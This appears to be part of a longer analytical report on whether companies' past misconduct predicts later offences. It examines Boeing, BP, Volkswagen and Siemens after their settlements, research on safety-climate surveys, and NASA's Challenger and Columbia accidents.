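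That same month, the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for safety violations, according to Insurance Journal. These included some connected with the door plug and interference with safety officials' independence. The violations dated from September 2023 to February 2024, so they are weak evidence of whether Boeing's later reforms worked.

Boeing bought Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the 737's fuselage, in December 2025, and Boeing (2026) presented the purchase as a commitment to safety and quality. The purchase could address a cause of the accident, because the damaged rivets had arrived on a fuselage from Spirit. Boeing also delivered 600 airliners in 2025, the most since 2018, but deliveries don't measure quality.

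Boeing made similar promises in 2015, so its statements are a poor guide to its conduct. Shareholders have sued it, alleging that it overstated its commitment to safety before the door plug failed. An appeals court ruled in July 2026 that they couldn't proceed as a class, but the ruling doesn't settle whether the allegation is true (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). The FAA's decisions are better evidence of improvement because its inspectors can see inside the factories. However, years of FAA action hadn't made Boeing fix its problem with removal records.

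A year without a serious accident wouldn't prove much about whether Boeing had improved. Suppose one in every 1,000 new aircraft had a dangerous hidden fault. The chance that none of 600 delivered aircraft had one would be 55%. If Boeing halved the fault rate, that chance would rise to 74%. Records of missing paperwork, false stamps and out-of-sequence work would show an improvement much sooner, because those problems are far more common than accidents.

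### What an observer could have predicted in 2020

By the end of 2020, the 2015 settlement was public, as were five further FAA cases with proposed penalties of about $30 million. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the 737 factory, had also told Congress in 2019 that before the crashes he had warned Boeing about exhausted workers and declining quality.

From this record, an observer could reasonably have predicted more production violations and more trouble with problems that Boeing had promised to fix. The second prediction would have been more useful, because any company that builds hundreds of aircraft under constant inspection will have some violations. Boeing had a documented habit of not correcting known faults, and replacing its chief executive in January 2020 was unlikely to change how every factory kept its records.

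Nobody could have predicted from the public record that a door plug would blow out. The most relevant warnings, Boeing's internal reports on stamping and its assessments of out-of-sequence work, became public only through the criminal case, and some of those assessments didn't exist until 2021.

The 2015 settlement would have been a much weaker guide to the MCAS deception. Someone who read it in 2016 might have expected late paperwork and badly supervised production, but would have had little reason to suspect that two pilots would mislead the FAA about flight-control software. The crashes might have led people to expect Boeing to deceive the FAA about another design, but so far no such deception has been proved.

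Boeing's record was therefore most useful for deciding where to look. In January 2021 prosecutors concentrated on the individuals behind the deception and decided Boeing didn't need a monitor. The FAA's cases pointed to the factories, where an inspector could have compared the parts workers had removed with the records they were supposed to create.

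## BP, Volkswagen and Siemens after their scandals

Critics often cite BP and Volkswagen, like Boeing, as companies that never learned, while compliance lawyers cite Siemens as one that did. These cases can suggest why a company reoffends or stops, but they can't show how often either happens, because people chose them for their outcomes.

Suppose 200 large companies settle serious cases and 20 of them offend again. Journalists might write at length about five of the 20 and present one of the other 180 as a model of reform. A reader who knew only those six stories would think five in six punished companies reoffend, when the true figure is one in ten.

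### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 other people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) blamed failings at every level of BP.

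Some of those failings dated from before BP took over the refinery in its 1999 merger with the oil company Amoco. OSHA had cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe in 1992, but withdrew the citation in a settlement. Amoco replaced the drum in 1997 without connecting it to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose something cheaper. In the thirty years before the explosion, 23 workers died at the refinery under Amoco and BP.

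BP inherited a dangerous refinery at Texas City and then cut its budget. Soon after the merger, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the refineries, and in 2004 executives asked for another 25%, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007). Internal reviews warned about Texas City every year from 2002. The site's 2005 safety plan listed a death at the refinery within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. As at Boeing, outsiders couldn't see the documents that contained the most useful warnings.

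### Why low injury rates missed the danger

BP judged the safety of its refineries mainly by their injury rates, and the rate at Texas City was very low. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, because those happen often. Preventing fires and explosions, which engineers call process safety, depends on things like working gauges and large enough relief valves, which campaigns about handrails and seat belts don't address.

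Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 1% yearly chance of an explosion. Its managers halve the injuries with a safety campaign but cut maintenance, which raises the yearly chance of an explosion to 3%. The refinery's injury record improves, and there is a 74% chance that no explosion will reveal the increased risk in the next ten years.

BP followed the Chemical Safety Board's advice and set up an outside panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. The panel concluded that improving injury rates had given BP false confidence (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). It found some tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at all five of BP's American refineries. Auditors kept reporting the same faults, which suggested that BP wasn't correcting their causes. The panel thought BP could have spotted many of these problems after a series of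 accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

The panel and the Chemical Safety Board disagreed somewhat about money. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence of BP deliberately skimping on safety, while the Board blamed drastic cost-cutting. The panel itself was more cautious, saying it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever withheld money on purpose. The panel and the Board could both be right, because executives can order a 25% cost cut without anyone choosing which safeguard to lose.

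The refinery had better warning signs than injuries. It had recorded eight earlier releases of vapour from the same drum but investigated only three. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes an American industry standard, published in 2010, under which companies now count leaks and other process failures. Like missing records at Boeing, leaks are common enough to reveal trouble before a disaster happens. Yet in 2010 BP's website still cited a 75% fall in injury rates and spills since 1999 as evidence of its commitment to safety, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation.

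### What BP did after its first settlements

In March 2006 a BP pipeline in Alaska leaked 200,000 gallons of crude oil onto the tundra and a frozen lake. The next year BP agreed to pay about $373 million over the Texas City explosion, the Alaskan leaks and a scheme to corner the market in propane (U.S. Department of Justice, *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million in Environmental Crimes, Fraud*, 2007). The agreement included a felony plea and a $50 million fine for Texas City, according to Insurance Journal (2007). The Alaskan subsidiary pleaded guilty to violating the Clean Water Act and received $20 million in penalties (WaterTech Online, *British Petroleum Exploration (Alaska) pleads guilty to violation of Clean Water Act*, 2007). The propane case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement.

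The improper propane trading took place in 2003 and 2004, according to BP (2007). So all three cases involved conduct from before the 2007 settlements, and they are better evidence of how widespread BP's problems were than of whether punishment worked. Poor maintenance could explain both the explosion and the spill, but not the rigging of propane prices.

The clearest relapse was at Texas City. BP settled with OSHA for $21 million in September 2005 and promised to find and fix hazards like those behind the explosion within four years. In October 2009, after a six-month inspection, OSHA accused it of 270 failures to correct hazards and 439 new wilful violations, and proposed a record $87.4 million in penalties (U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labors OSHA issues record-breaking fines to BP*). Four more workers had died at the refinery in separate accidents since the explosion.

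OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* explains that a clerical error had duplicated 29 of the uncorrected hazards, which leaves 241 and a penalty of $50.6 million. BP agreed in 2010 to pay all of it. OSHA acknowledged that BP had made many safety improvements but said it had broken several extremely important terms of the settlement (U.S. Department of Labor (2010)). This is strong evidence that BP's misconduct persisted, because the company knew about these hazards, had promised to fix them and had already seen the harm they could cause.

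OSHA withdrew or downgraded most of the 439 new violations. In 2012 BP accepted 57 as wilful, and OSHA withdrew 110 after BP showed that the equipment was out of service, met the standard or wasn't subject to it. OSHA moved most of the others into less serious categories, and 30 remained in dispute (U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*).

A company can have a second accident without committing a second offence. Another BP pipeline in Alaska burst in November 2009, while the company's Alaskan subsidiary was on probation for the 2006 spill. Prosecutors said this violated its probation, but the judge ruled that they hadn't proved criminal negligence (Loy, *Judge rules BP didn't violate probation*).

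### BP compared with other refiners

The Center for Public Integrity compared BP with its competitors using OSHA inspections from June 2007 to February 2010. BP received 829 of the industry's 851 wilful citations, or 97%. BP received 862 citations of all kinds, compared with 127 for Sunoco, 119 for ConocoPhillips and 101 for Citgo.

The Center didn't adjust for size, but size can't explain a gap this big. BP's citations came from two refineries, Texas City and one near Toledo, Ohio, which could process 475,000 and 160,000 barrels of oil a day, according to the Sentinel-Tribune's *Federal investigators find operating, training deficiencies contributed to fatal BP Products refinery* (2023). Sunoco's 127 citations would match BP's rate per barrel only if they came from refineries with a combined capacity of about 94,000 barrels a day. The equivalent capacity is about 88,000 for ConocoPhillips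 and 74,000 for Citgo. All three companies had several times that capacity, though OSHA may not have inspected all of it.

Inspection effort explains more of the gap. A former Chemical Safety Board investigator told the Center that OSHA spent six months at Texas City, whereas its national programme covered only one or two units at each refinery. OSHA also classified most of BP's violations as "egregious", which let it penalise each instance separately, so ten faulty valves could count as ten violations at BP but one at a competitor.

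Many of the citations also failed on appeal. At Toledo, OSHA alleged 65 wilful violations of its process safety rules. A judge upheld five, all as serious rather than wilful. In *Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc*, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission then reviewed 56 of the 65 and upheld two. Much of the case concerned pressure loss in the pipes leading to relief valves. OSHA insisted on a limit of 3%, but the industry standard allowed more if an engineering analysis supported it. The same inspection had found that BP was complying with an earlier settlement at Toledo, according to Safety News Alert's *Judge reduces BP penalties for OSHA violations from $3M to $80K*.

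If only the 57 wilful violations that BP accepted at Texas City count, its share of refiners' wilful violations falls from 97% to about 72%, even if all 22 citations against other refiners were sound. That is still a large share for one refinery, though OSHA also searched that refinery the hardest. BP was probably worse than its competitors, but by much less than the 97% figure suggests. The 241 hazards it left uncorrected after its settlement are better evidence against it than that figure.

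A refinery with few citations was not necessarily safe. Regulators cited Tesoro's refinery in Washington State for 17 serious violations in 2008 and then dropped 14 of them. In April 2010 a fire there killed seven workers.

### Deepwater Horizon

Less than three weeks after the Tesoro fire, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. Workers had misread a pressure test that indicated the well wasn't sealed. On the day of the accident, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

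BP subsidiaries were still on probation over Texas City and Alaska at the time. But the 2005 settlement covered a single refinery and the Baker panel had examined only refineries, so nobody had made BP change how it drilled wells. Tony Hayward had become chief executive in 2007, promising to focus on safety. He had previously run exploration and production, the division responsible for drilling.

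The accident therefore suggests that the refinery reforms hadn't spread to the rest of BP, but it is poor evidence that they failed. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault, with the rest going to Transocean and to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. The presidential commission that investigated the spill thought the underlying problems extended across the industry.

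In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 crimes, including 11 counts of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress by misleading it about how fast the oil was leaking. It also agreed to pay $4 billion and accept five years of probation, with one monitor for process safety and another for ethics. Two weeks later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred BP from new federal contracts. The ban lasted until March 2014, when BP accepted five years of outside checks on its safety and ethics.

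BP's annual reports suggest that it improved after that. The reported number of leaks and other process failures in the most serious category fell from 74 in 2011 to 16 in 2018. Some of the fall came from having fewer plants. In 2013 BP sold Texas City and another large refinery, which together made up about half of its American refining capacity. BP compiled the figures itself, but they do measure the relevant kind of danger.

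### The deaths at Toledo

On September 20, 2022, two brothers who worked at the Toledo refinery opened a vessel to drain it during an emergency. This released naphtha, a flammable liquid that they may have mistaken for a mostly water-based solution. The naphtha formed a vapour cloud and caught fire, killing them both. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) called it the largest fatal incident at a BP-operated American refinery since 2005. In the 12 hours before the fire, the control room received 3,712 alarms, about five a minute.

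At both Toledo and Texas City, a tower overflowed while operators didn't realise how full it was. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) found that BP could have prevented the Toledo deaths by applying what it had learned from the Texas City explosion. BP had also had a warning at Toledo itself in 2019, when naphtha flowed into the same vessel and staff drained it without a fire. BP's investigators recommended fixes only for a blocked piece of equipment and nothing to stop naphtha from reaching the vessel again. Fan and colleagues found similarly narrow corrections after OSHA citations.

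In 2007, the Baker panel had criticised Toledo for a lack of trust and openness between managers and workers. It made the same criticism of Texas City and of Whiting, in Indiana, but saw signs of improvement at those two and mentioned none at Toledo. The fatal accident at Toledo in 2022 is only weak evidence that the panel's findings were predictive, because BP was by then running just three American refineries, and a fatal accident at one of them had a one in three chance of being at Toledo by luck alone.

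BP sold its share of the refinery to the Canadian company Cenovus in February 2023. The Chemical Safety Board therefore addressed its recommendations for the plant to a Cenovus subsidiary and made none to BP. The deaths remain part of BP's history, but Cenovus now owns the equipment and employs many of the staff. BP had similarly taken over the drum from Amoco.

### Volkswagen's two emissions cases

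In 1973 the EPA discovered that Volkswagen had sold about 25,000 cars with temperature-sensing switches that could turn down their pollution controls, and hadn't told the agency about the switches. Volkswagen settled for $120,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars recognised when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million of them worldwide, including nearly 600,000 in the United States.

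Volkswagen later admitted that supervisors had turned to the software around 2006 because they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet new American emissions limits and sell. After independent road tests exposed the high emissions in 2014, employees lied to regulators for more than a year, and some destroyed documents. In March 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

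The EPA also made General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and Toyota stop using similar temperature switches in the early 1970s, so Volkswagen's use of them is weak evidence that it had been cheating for forty years. General Motors settled another case in 1995, over Cadillacs whose pollution controls weakened when the air conditioning was on, and Ford settled one over its vans in 1998. Like Volkswagen, both companies had an early case and a later one, though over a shorter period.

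A second case after such a long time isn't surprising. If each carmaker had a 1% chance of an emissions case every year, whatever its past, about a third of those caught in 1973 would be caught again by 2015. Probably no one behind the 1973 switches was still making decisions at Volkswagen in 2006. The temptation to evade emissions limits lasted, as it did with Cummins and its truck engines, and official tests are predictable enough to cheat. So the 1973 case was a good reason to test diesel cars on the road, but not to test Volkswagen's first.

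The scale of the later fraud and the long cover-up set Volkswagen apart and suggest that something was wrong inside the company, but its 1973 record isn't evidence of that. Scandals within about ten years of the decision to use the software are somewhat better evidence, although they involved different offences. Volkswagen paid General Motors $100 million in 1997 to settle a dispute over stolen trade secrets, and in 2005 it emerged that managers had been buying the favour of employee representatives with money and luxury trips.

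### Volkswagen since the plea

Volkswagen's plea agreement required a monitor for three years. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, took the job and complained in his first public report that Volkswagen was withholding some documents, citing privacy and legal privilege. In September 2020 he certified that the company's compliance programme was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect fraud and environmental violations.

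Ten months later, the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million for colluding with BMW and Daimler over emissions technology. The companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, partly by agreeing on tank sizes for the cleaning fluid. The collusion ran from 2009 to 2014, ending before the diesel scandal broke, so the fine doesn't show a relapse after the monitor left. It is more evidence that the whole German car industry had a problem with diesel.

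Volkswagen may have stayed in another cartel after its guilty plea. In April 2025 the Commission fined it about €128 million for a scheme in which carmakers agreed not to pay dismantlers for recycling old cars and not to compete in advertising how recyclable their cars were. The Commission found that the cartel ran from 2002 to September 2017, six months after Volkswagen pleaded guilty to fraud. If Volkswagen took part until the end, this was an old offence that continued after a punishment, like Akzo Nobel's second cartel. The Commission fined fifteen carmakers, though, so Volkswagen's conduct was not unusual in the industry.

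Even Volkswagen's repair of its diesel cars ended up in court. The new software no longer detected tests, but it reduced the cleaning of exhaust gas when the outside temperature was below 15°C or above 33°C. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such software is generally illegal, because it weakens emission controls for much of the year in a European climate. The software closely resembles the switches of 1973, but this time the German regulator had approved it and other carmakers used something similar, so it is weak evidence that Volkswagen was still trying to deceive anyone.

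### Siemens after the bribery settlements

Siemens, the German engineering company, ran one of the largest bribery schemes ever uncovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission counted more than 4,000 bribes to foreign officials between 2001 and 2007, totaling about $1.4 billion. Munich prosecutors raided the company in November 2006. In December 2008 it pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking the accounting rules of the American anti-bribery law. It paid American and German authorities about $1.6 billion.

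Siemens's chief executive and chairman both left in 2007. Peter Löscher, who came from the drug company Merck, became the first outsider to run Siemens. He wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2012 that within months he had replaced about 80% of top executives, 70% of the next level down and 40% of the level below that. Siemens also expanded its compliance staff from fewer than 100 people to more than 500 and offered an amnesty to employees who confessed. It cut back its use of outside sales consultants, who had passed on many of the bribes. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, monitored the company for four years.

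In the fifteen years after the plea, Siemens had no second bribery case of similar size. But in 2013 it told Brazil's competition authority about a cartel in train and metro contracts. The authority later dated the cartel from the late 1990s to 2013, so Siemens may still have belonged to it after the plea. Siemens avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. A working compliance department should report a cartel, but Siemens also had a strong financial incentive to do so before another member did.

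The Siemens case that most resembles a relapse came from its energy business. In 2019 employees of an American subsidiary obtained competitors' confidential bids for a power plant contract in Virginia from someone working for the customer. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay $104 million. The offense differed from the company's earlier bribery of foreign officials, but both were attempts to win large contracts by cheating.

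Siemens Energy's conviction doesn't appear on Siemens's record because Siemens spun off that business in 2020. Siemens has sold or spun off several large businesses since 2008, including the one most likely to bid for power plants. Its record is cleaner partly because the company is smaller and has fewer government contracts that it could pay bribes to win.

Germany let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes until 1999, so many Siemens managers had started their careers when such payments were normal. Enforcement then became much stricter for all companies, so Siemens would probably have improved somewhat even under its old managers. A fair test of its reforms would compare it with similar German exporters that never faced a case.

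### What differed between the three companies

| | BP | Volkswagen | Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next chief executive | Insider, 2007 | Insider from Porsche, a subsidiary, 2015 | Outsider, 2007 |
| Profit behind the offence | Savings on maintenance and time, still available | Cheap diesel engines, dropped in the United States | Contracts won by bribery, harder to get under stricter enforcement |
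| Outside checking | Refineries only until 2013 | Fraud and emissions, 2017–2020 | Bribery, across the company, for four years |
| Later trouble | Uncorrected hazards by 2009, Deepwater Horizon in 2010, Toledo in 2022 | Recycling cartel until 2017 | Stolen bid information in 2019 |

Siemens changed far more of its leadership than the other two. That fits Simpson and Koper's finding that antitrust offending fell after a change of chief executive. BP replaced John Browne with Hayward, its head of exploration and production (Latest Market Buzz, 2007). Volkswagen promoted the head of Porsche. It also hired a former judge from Daimler as its board member for integrity, but the judge left after 13 months. However, an insider, Joe Kaeser, replaced Löscher at Siemens in 2013, and the company didn't return to large-scale bribery. Perhaps an outsider matters most at the start, when someone has to dismiss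 people who have worked together for decades.

The source of the profit may matter at least as much. Siemens could forbid bribes, close the secret accounts that paid for them and still sell turbines. Volkswagen could stop selling diesels in the United States. BP had no single practice or product it could drop, because putting off a repair at any refinery or well saves money today and usually causes no accident. If this explanation is right, forbidden acts should be easier to stop than neglect. Boeing's factories fit this explanation too, since skipping the record of a part's removal saves time and usually does no harm.

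Outside monitoring at all three companies was limited in scope or duration. The Baker panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board on safety for five years, according to CNNMoney, and one of the panel's members then did this for the refineries. The Deepwater Horizon disaster happened in another part of the company. Volkswagen's monitor wasn't looking for cartels, and the theft of bid information came years after Siemens's monitor had left. These cases don't show that misconduct moves to wherever nobody is checking, because most of what a large company does is outside any monitor's remit and most later misconduct would happen there by chance.

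Three companies are too few to tell which of these differences mattered. Siemens had an outsider in charge, a company-wide monitor and stricter law all at once, and BP had none of these in 2007. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to list every large company that settled a serious case over the same period, including the ones nobody wrote about, and record which changes each company made and what it did next.

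The time between offences is perhaps the hardest difference among the three companies to interpret. Five years passed between BP's Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters, about ten and a half between Siemens's plea and the theft of bid information, and more than forty between Volkswagen's emissions cases. BP offers the best evidence of persistence, because many of the same executives were still there and the company had still not fixed hazards from the first disaster. Under the Justice Department's present rules, the Siemens plea would count for less in judging the 2019 offence, because it was just over ten years old. That seems reasonable for a company that had replaced most of its senior managers, but the same rule would apply to one that had kept them all.

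## Surveys and accident investigations on whether safety culture persists

Predicting a company's conduct from its record assumes that something inside the company lasts. The panels that examined BP's refineries and Boeing looked for that continuity in safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation handles danger in practice. A company that was careless five years ago probably still is if its safety culture changes slowly, but its old record is a poor guide if the culture changes quickly.

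### How researchers measure safety culture

Habits and priorities are hard to observe directly, so most researchers measure safety climate, which is narrower. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) define it as employees' perceptions of their workplace's safety policies, procedures and practices. Employees rate their agreement with a list of statements, and researchers average the ratings for each team or site.

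*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a questionnaire with 60 statements for workers at American nuclear plants. One was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Others were about whether the plant rewarded people for reporting safety problems, and whether employees were afraid to tell a supervisor about their own mistakes.

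Nearly all the nuclear workers agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, so their answers to that statement barely distinguished one plant from another. Questions about how dangerous a job is can also mislead. Roofers may call their work dangerous because roofs are high, even if their employer is very careful. Beus and colleagues found that such questions made the link between injuries and safety climate look stronger than it was. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) compared general questionnaires with ones written for a single industry.

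Inspectors can look for signs of safety culture in how a plant operates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, put more effort into this after a damaged reactor vessel head was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. If a worker does maintenance without an approved work order, an inspector can record the lapse and label it as a sign of a wider weakness. Four lapses with the same label within a year can lead the NRC to treat the weakness as plant-wide. Expert panels also interview employees. Interviews can uncover reasons that a questionnaire misses, but they are harder to compare between companies.

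### How well the scores predict injuries

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have found fewer injuries where safety climate is better. Beus and colleagues, like Sharon Clarke in 2006, separated studies that counted injuries after the safety climate survey from studies that counted them before it. Michael Christian and colleagues combined the two kinds in 2009.

| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Correlation |
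|---|---|---|
| Clarke, 2006 | Climate and later injuries | −0.33 |
| Clarke, 2006 | Injuries and later climate | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues, 2009 | Climate of groups and injuries, before or after | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues, 2010 | Climate of groups and later injuries | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues, 2010 | Injuries and later climate of groups | −0.29 |

A correlation of −0.24 is useful but modest. If a regulator ranked 200 workplaces by climate score, about 58 of the 100 with the worst scores would go on to have more injuries than the typical workplace, compared with about 42 of the 100 with the best scores. The correlation also varied a lot between studies. The most reliable predictor was whether employees thought managers were committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30 across ten studies.

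*How is safety climate formed* (He and colleagues, 2019) still calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, but it cites these older meta-analyses as evidence.

The pooled studies are weak evidence of persistence because researchers counted injuries for only about nine months after the survey, on average. Those who counted for longer found weaker links between safety climate and injuries, which is surprising because injuries are rare and a longer count should be less affected by chance. The climate may have changed in the meantime, but Beus and colleagues had only 11 studies with which to test this.

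### Whether bad scores cause accidents or accidents cause bad scores

Managers who ignore safety probably cause injuries, but injuries can also lower safety survey scores, since people who have just seen a colleague hurt will think less of their employer's precautions. Clarke found that scores were more strongly linked to injuries after the survey. Beus and colleagues found a stronger link to injuries before it, though they describe the difference as very small. Clarke combined individual and group scores, which may explain the disagreement.

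Persistent differences between workplaces would also produce similar correlations in both directions. A factory with unguarded machines will have injuries before and after a survey, and its workers will give it a low score, so the score would predict injuries without causing them.

The pooled correlations don't show whether surveys give a regulator information that the injury record doesn't, because they don't compare workplaces that had the same number of injuries beforehand. If low scores mostly reflect past injuries, the regulator could count the injuries and skip the survey.

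Better scores aren't proof of reform either. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* describes a manufacturer whose employees answered the same questionnaire twice, a year apart. The size of the change in their scores didn't necessarily match the change in how safely they worked.

### Nuclear plants a year later

In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues surveyed 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, nearly every one in the United States. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows six of those measures.

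| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Lapses that inspectors labelled as signs of wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall survey score's average correlation with all 11 measures was about −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011, so the score seems to have lost none of its predictive value within a year. Morrow and colleagues write that the links tended to be stronger in the same year as the survey, which may be true of the survey's separate parts.

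They also report no significant link between the overall score and worker accidents. But the 2011 figure of −0.25 narrowly missed significance, and worker injuries are a poor measure of the risk of a major accident at a nuclear plant, as they are at a refinery.

Some of the other measures overlap with the survey. Employees who distrust their managers will probably give low scores and also complain to the NRC, and an inspector who labels a lapse as a sign of wider weakness is already judging the culture. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are better tests because they depend less on opinion. The survey's nine parts also produced 198 correlations over the two years, so some must be due to chance. For example, sites with better-rated training tended to have fewer shutdowns in 2010 (a correlation of −0.46), but the correlation was close to zero in 2011 (−0.09).

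The study can't show that culture persisted, because Morrow and colleagues ran the survey only once. They also didn't check whether the survey scores predicted 2011 performance better than 2010 performance did.

### Why bad habits might last

The best-known theory of how bad habits take hold comes from sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas inside the joints of its booster rockets. Gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, but NASA kept flying. Hours before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (about 12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

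*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains what Vaughan called "the normalization of deviance", in which people gradually redefine a fault as normal. The first decision to tolerate the damage set a precedent, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. But safe returns can be very weak evidence. If a fault gives every flight a 2% chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row still have a 62% chance of succeeding, and the shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger was lost. PSNet (2005), a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, notes that Vaughan also blamed groups within NASA for keeping knowledge to themselves.

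Her evidence includes documents that NASA's staff wrote before anyone knew the outcome, which makes it stronger than recollections. But it covers a single case, so it can't show how often tolerated faults lead to disaster.

Rule-breaking could also outlast the people who started it. In 2003 the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand argued that newcomers learn it as part of the job. A recruit might help with something trivial, hear colleagues explain why it is harmless, and be too implicated to object by the time the misconduct becomes serious. Their theory doesn't establish how often this happens. The financial advisers who broke the rules and then moved to firms with more misconduct fit the theory only loosely, since those firms may have attracted people who were already willing to break rules.

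Production pressure could have the same effect without any shared belief that cutting corners is acceptable. A careful new manager who inherits the old deadline and a smaller budget may make the same choices, in which case replacing managers won't help much.

### Why lessons might fade

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that organisations alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals. After a serious error, managers concentrate more on safety and less on efficiency or new products. As the memory of the error fades, they shift their attention back to those other goals until the next error.

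Researchers developed a theory of why organisations repeat big mistakes from NASA's accidents and tested it on 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of the companies had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a prominent new warning to its label. Afterwards, these companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). The effect then weakened. The researchers suggest that the reasons include staff turnover, new leaders, reorganisations, pressure from investors and long periods without trouble.

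The pattern is consistent with forgetting, but there are other possible explanations. A company that withdraws a profitable drug has less money for research, and regulators may demand more trials from it. Patents and trials show where a company puts its effort, but they don't measure whether its drugs become safer.

If the theory is right, a company is safest soon after an accident, and ten years without one are not a good reason to be less careful. Violations also seem to have risen again after corporate monitors left, which would fit the same pattern. A company could also have both problems, with a lasting weakness that it suppresses for a few years after each disaster.

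### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Foam insulation from the fuel tank had hit the shuttle's wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had changed a good deal since the Challenger accident but had never fixed the institutional failings behind it.

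| | After Challenger | By 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | NASA redesigned the booster joint and took 32 months to fly again | Managers treated foam strikes as routine |
| Safety staff | New safety office at headquarters, with less authority than an inquiry had recommended | Safety staff again failed to challenge decisions |
| Contractors | Reforms to improve the flow of information | Later managers had undone reforms and cut oversight staff |
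| Schedule | No more launches of private satellites | Pressure to finish the International Space Station |
| Leaders | New directors at three major centres | Old culture largely intact |

The decisions about foam closely resembled those about the seals. In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower classification than similar earlier foam strikes, set a deadline for fixing the problem, then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

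But the warnings were easier to see before Challenger, when engineers wrote a series of documents showing growing alarm about the seals. The Board found no similar series about foam, so an outsider searching the files for such warnings might well have missed the problem.

The pressure on NASA had in some ways grown. The shuttle programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Between 1993 and 2002, its contractor workforce fell by 40% and NASA's own staff on the programme fell by 55%, which left fewer people to check the contractors' work. The Board warned that resignations and transfers alone wouldn't solve NASA's problems. That warning challenges the Justice Department's assumption that misconduct under the same management deserves the most weight, at least where the danger comes from budgets and deadlines.

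The Board described parts of the 1986 culture as unchanged, but schedule pressure and weak safety oversight as having returned, so its account fits both persistence and forgetting. Yearly measurements might have shown which description was right, but the Board had to reconstruct seventeen years from documents and interviews. One reform that did last was the emergency plan NASA drew up after Challenger, under which the Board began its work, as Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited*.

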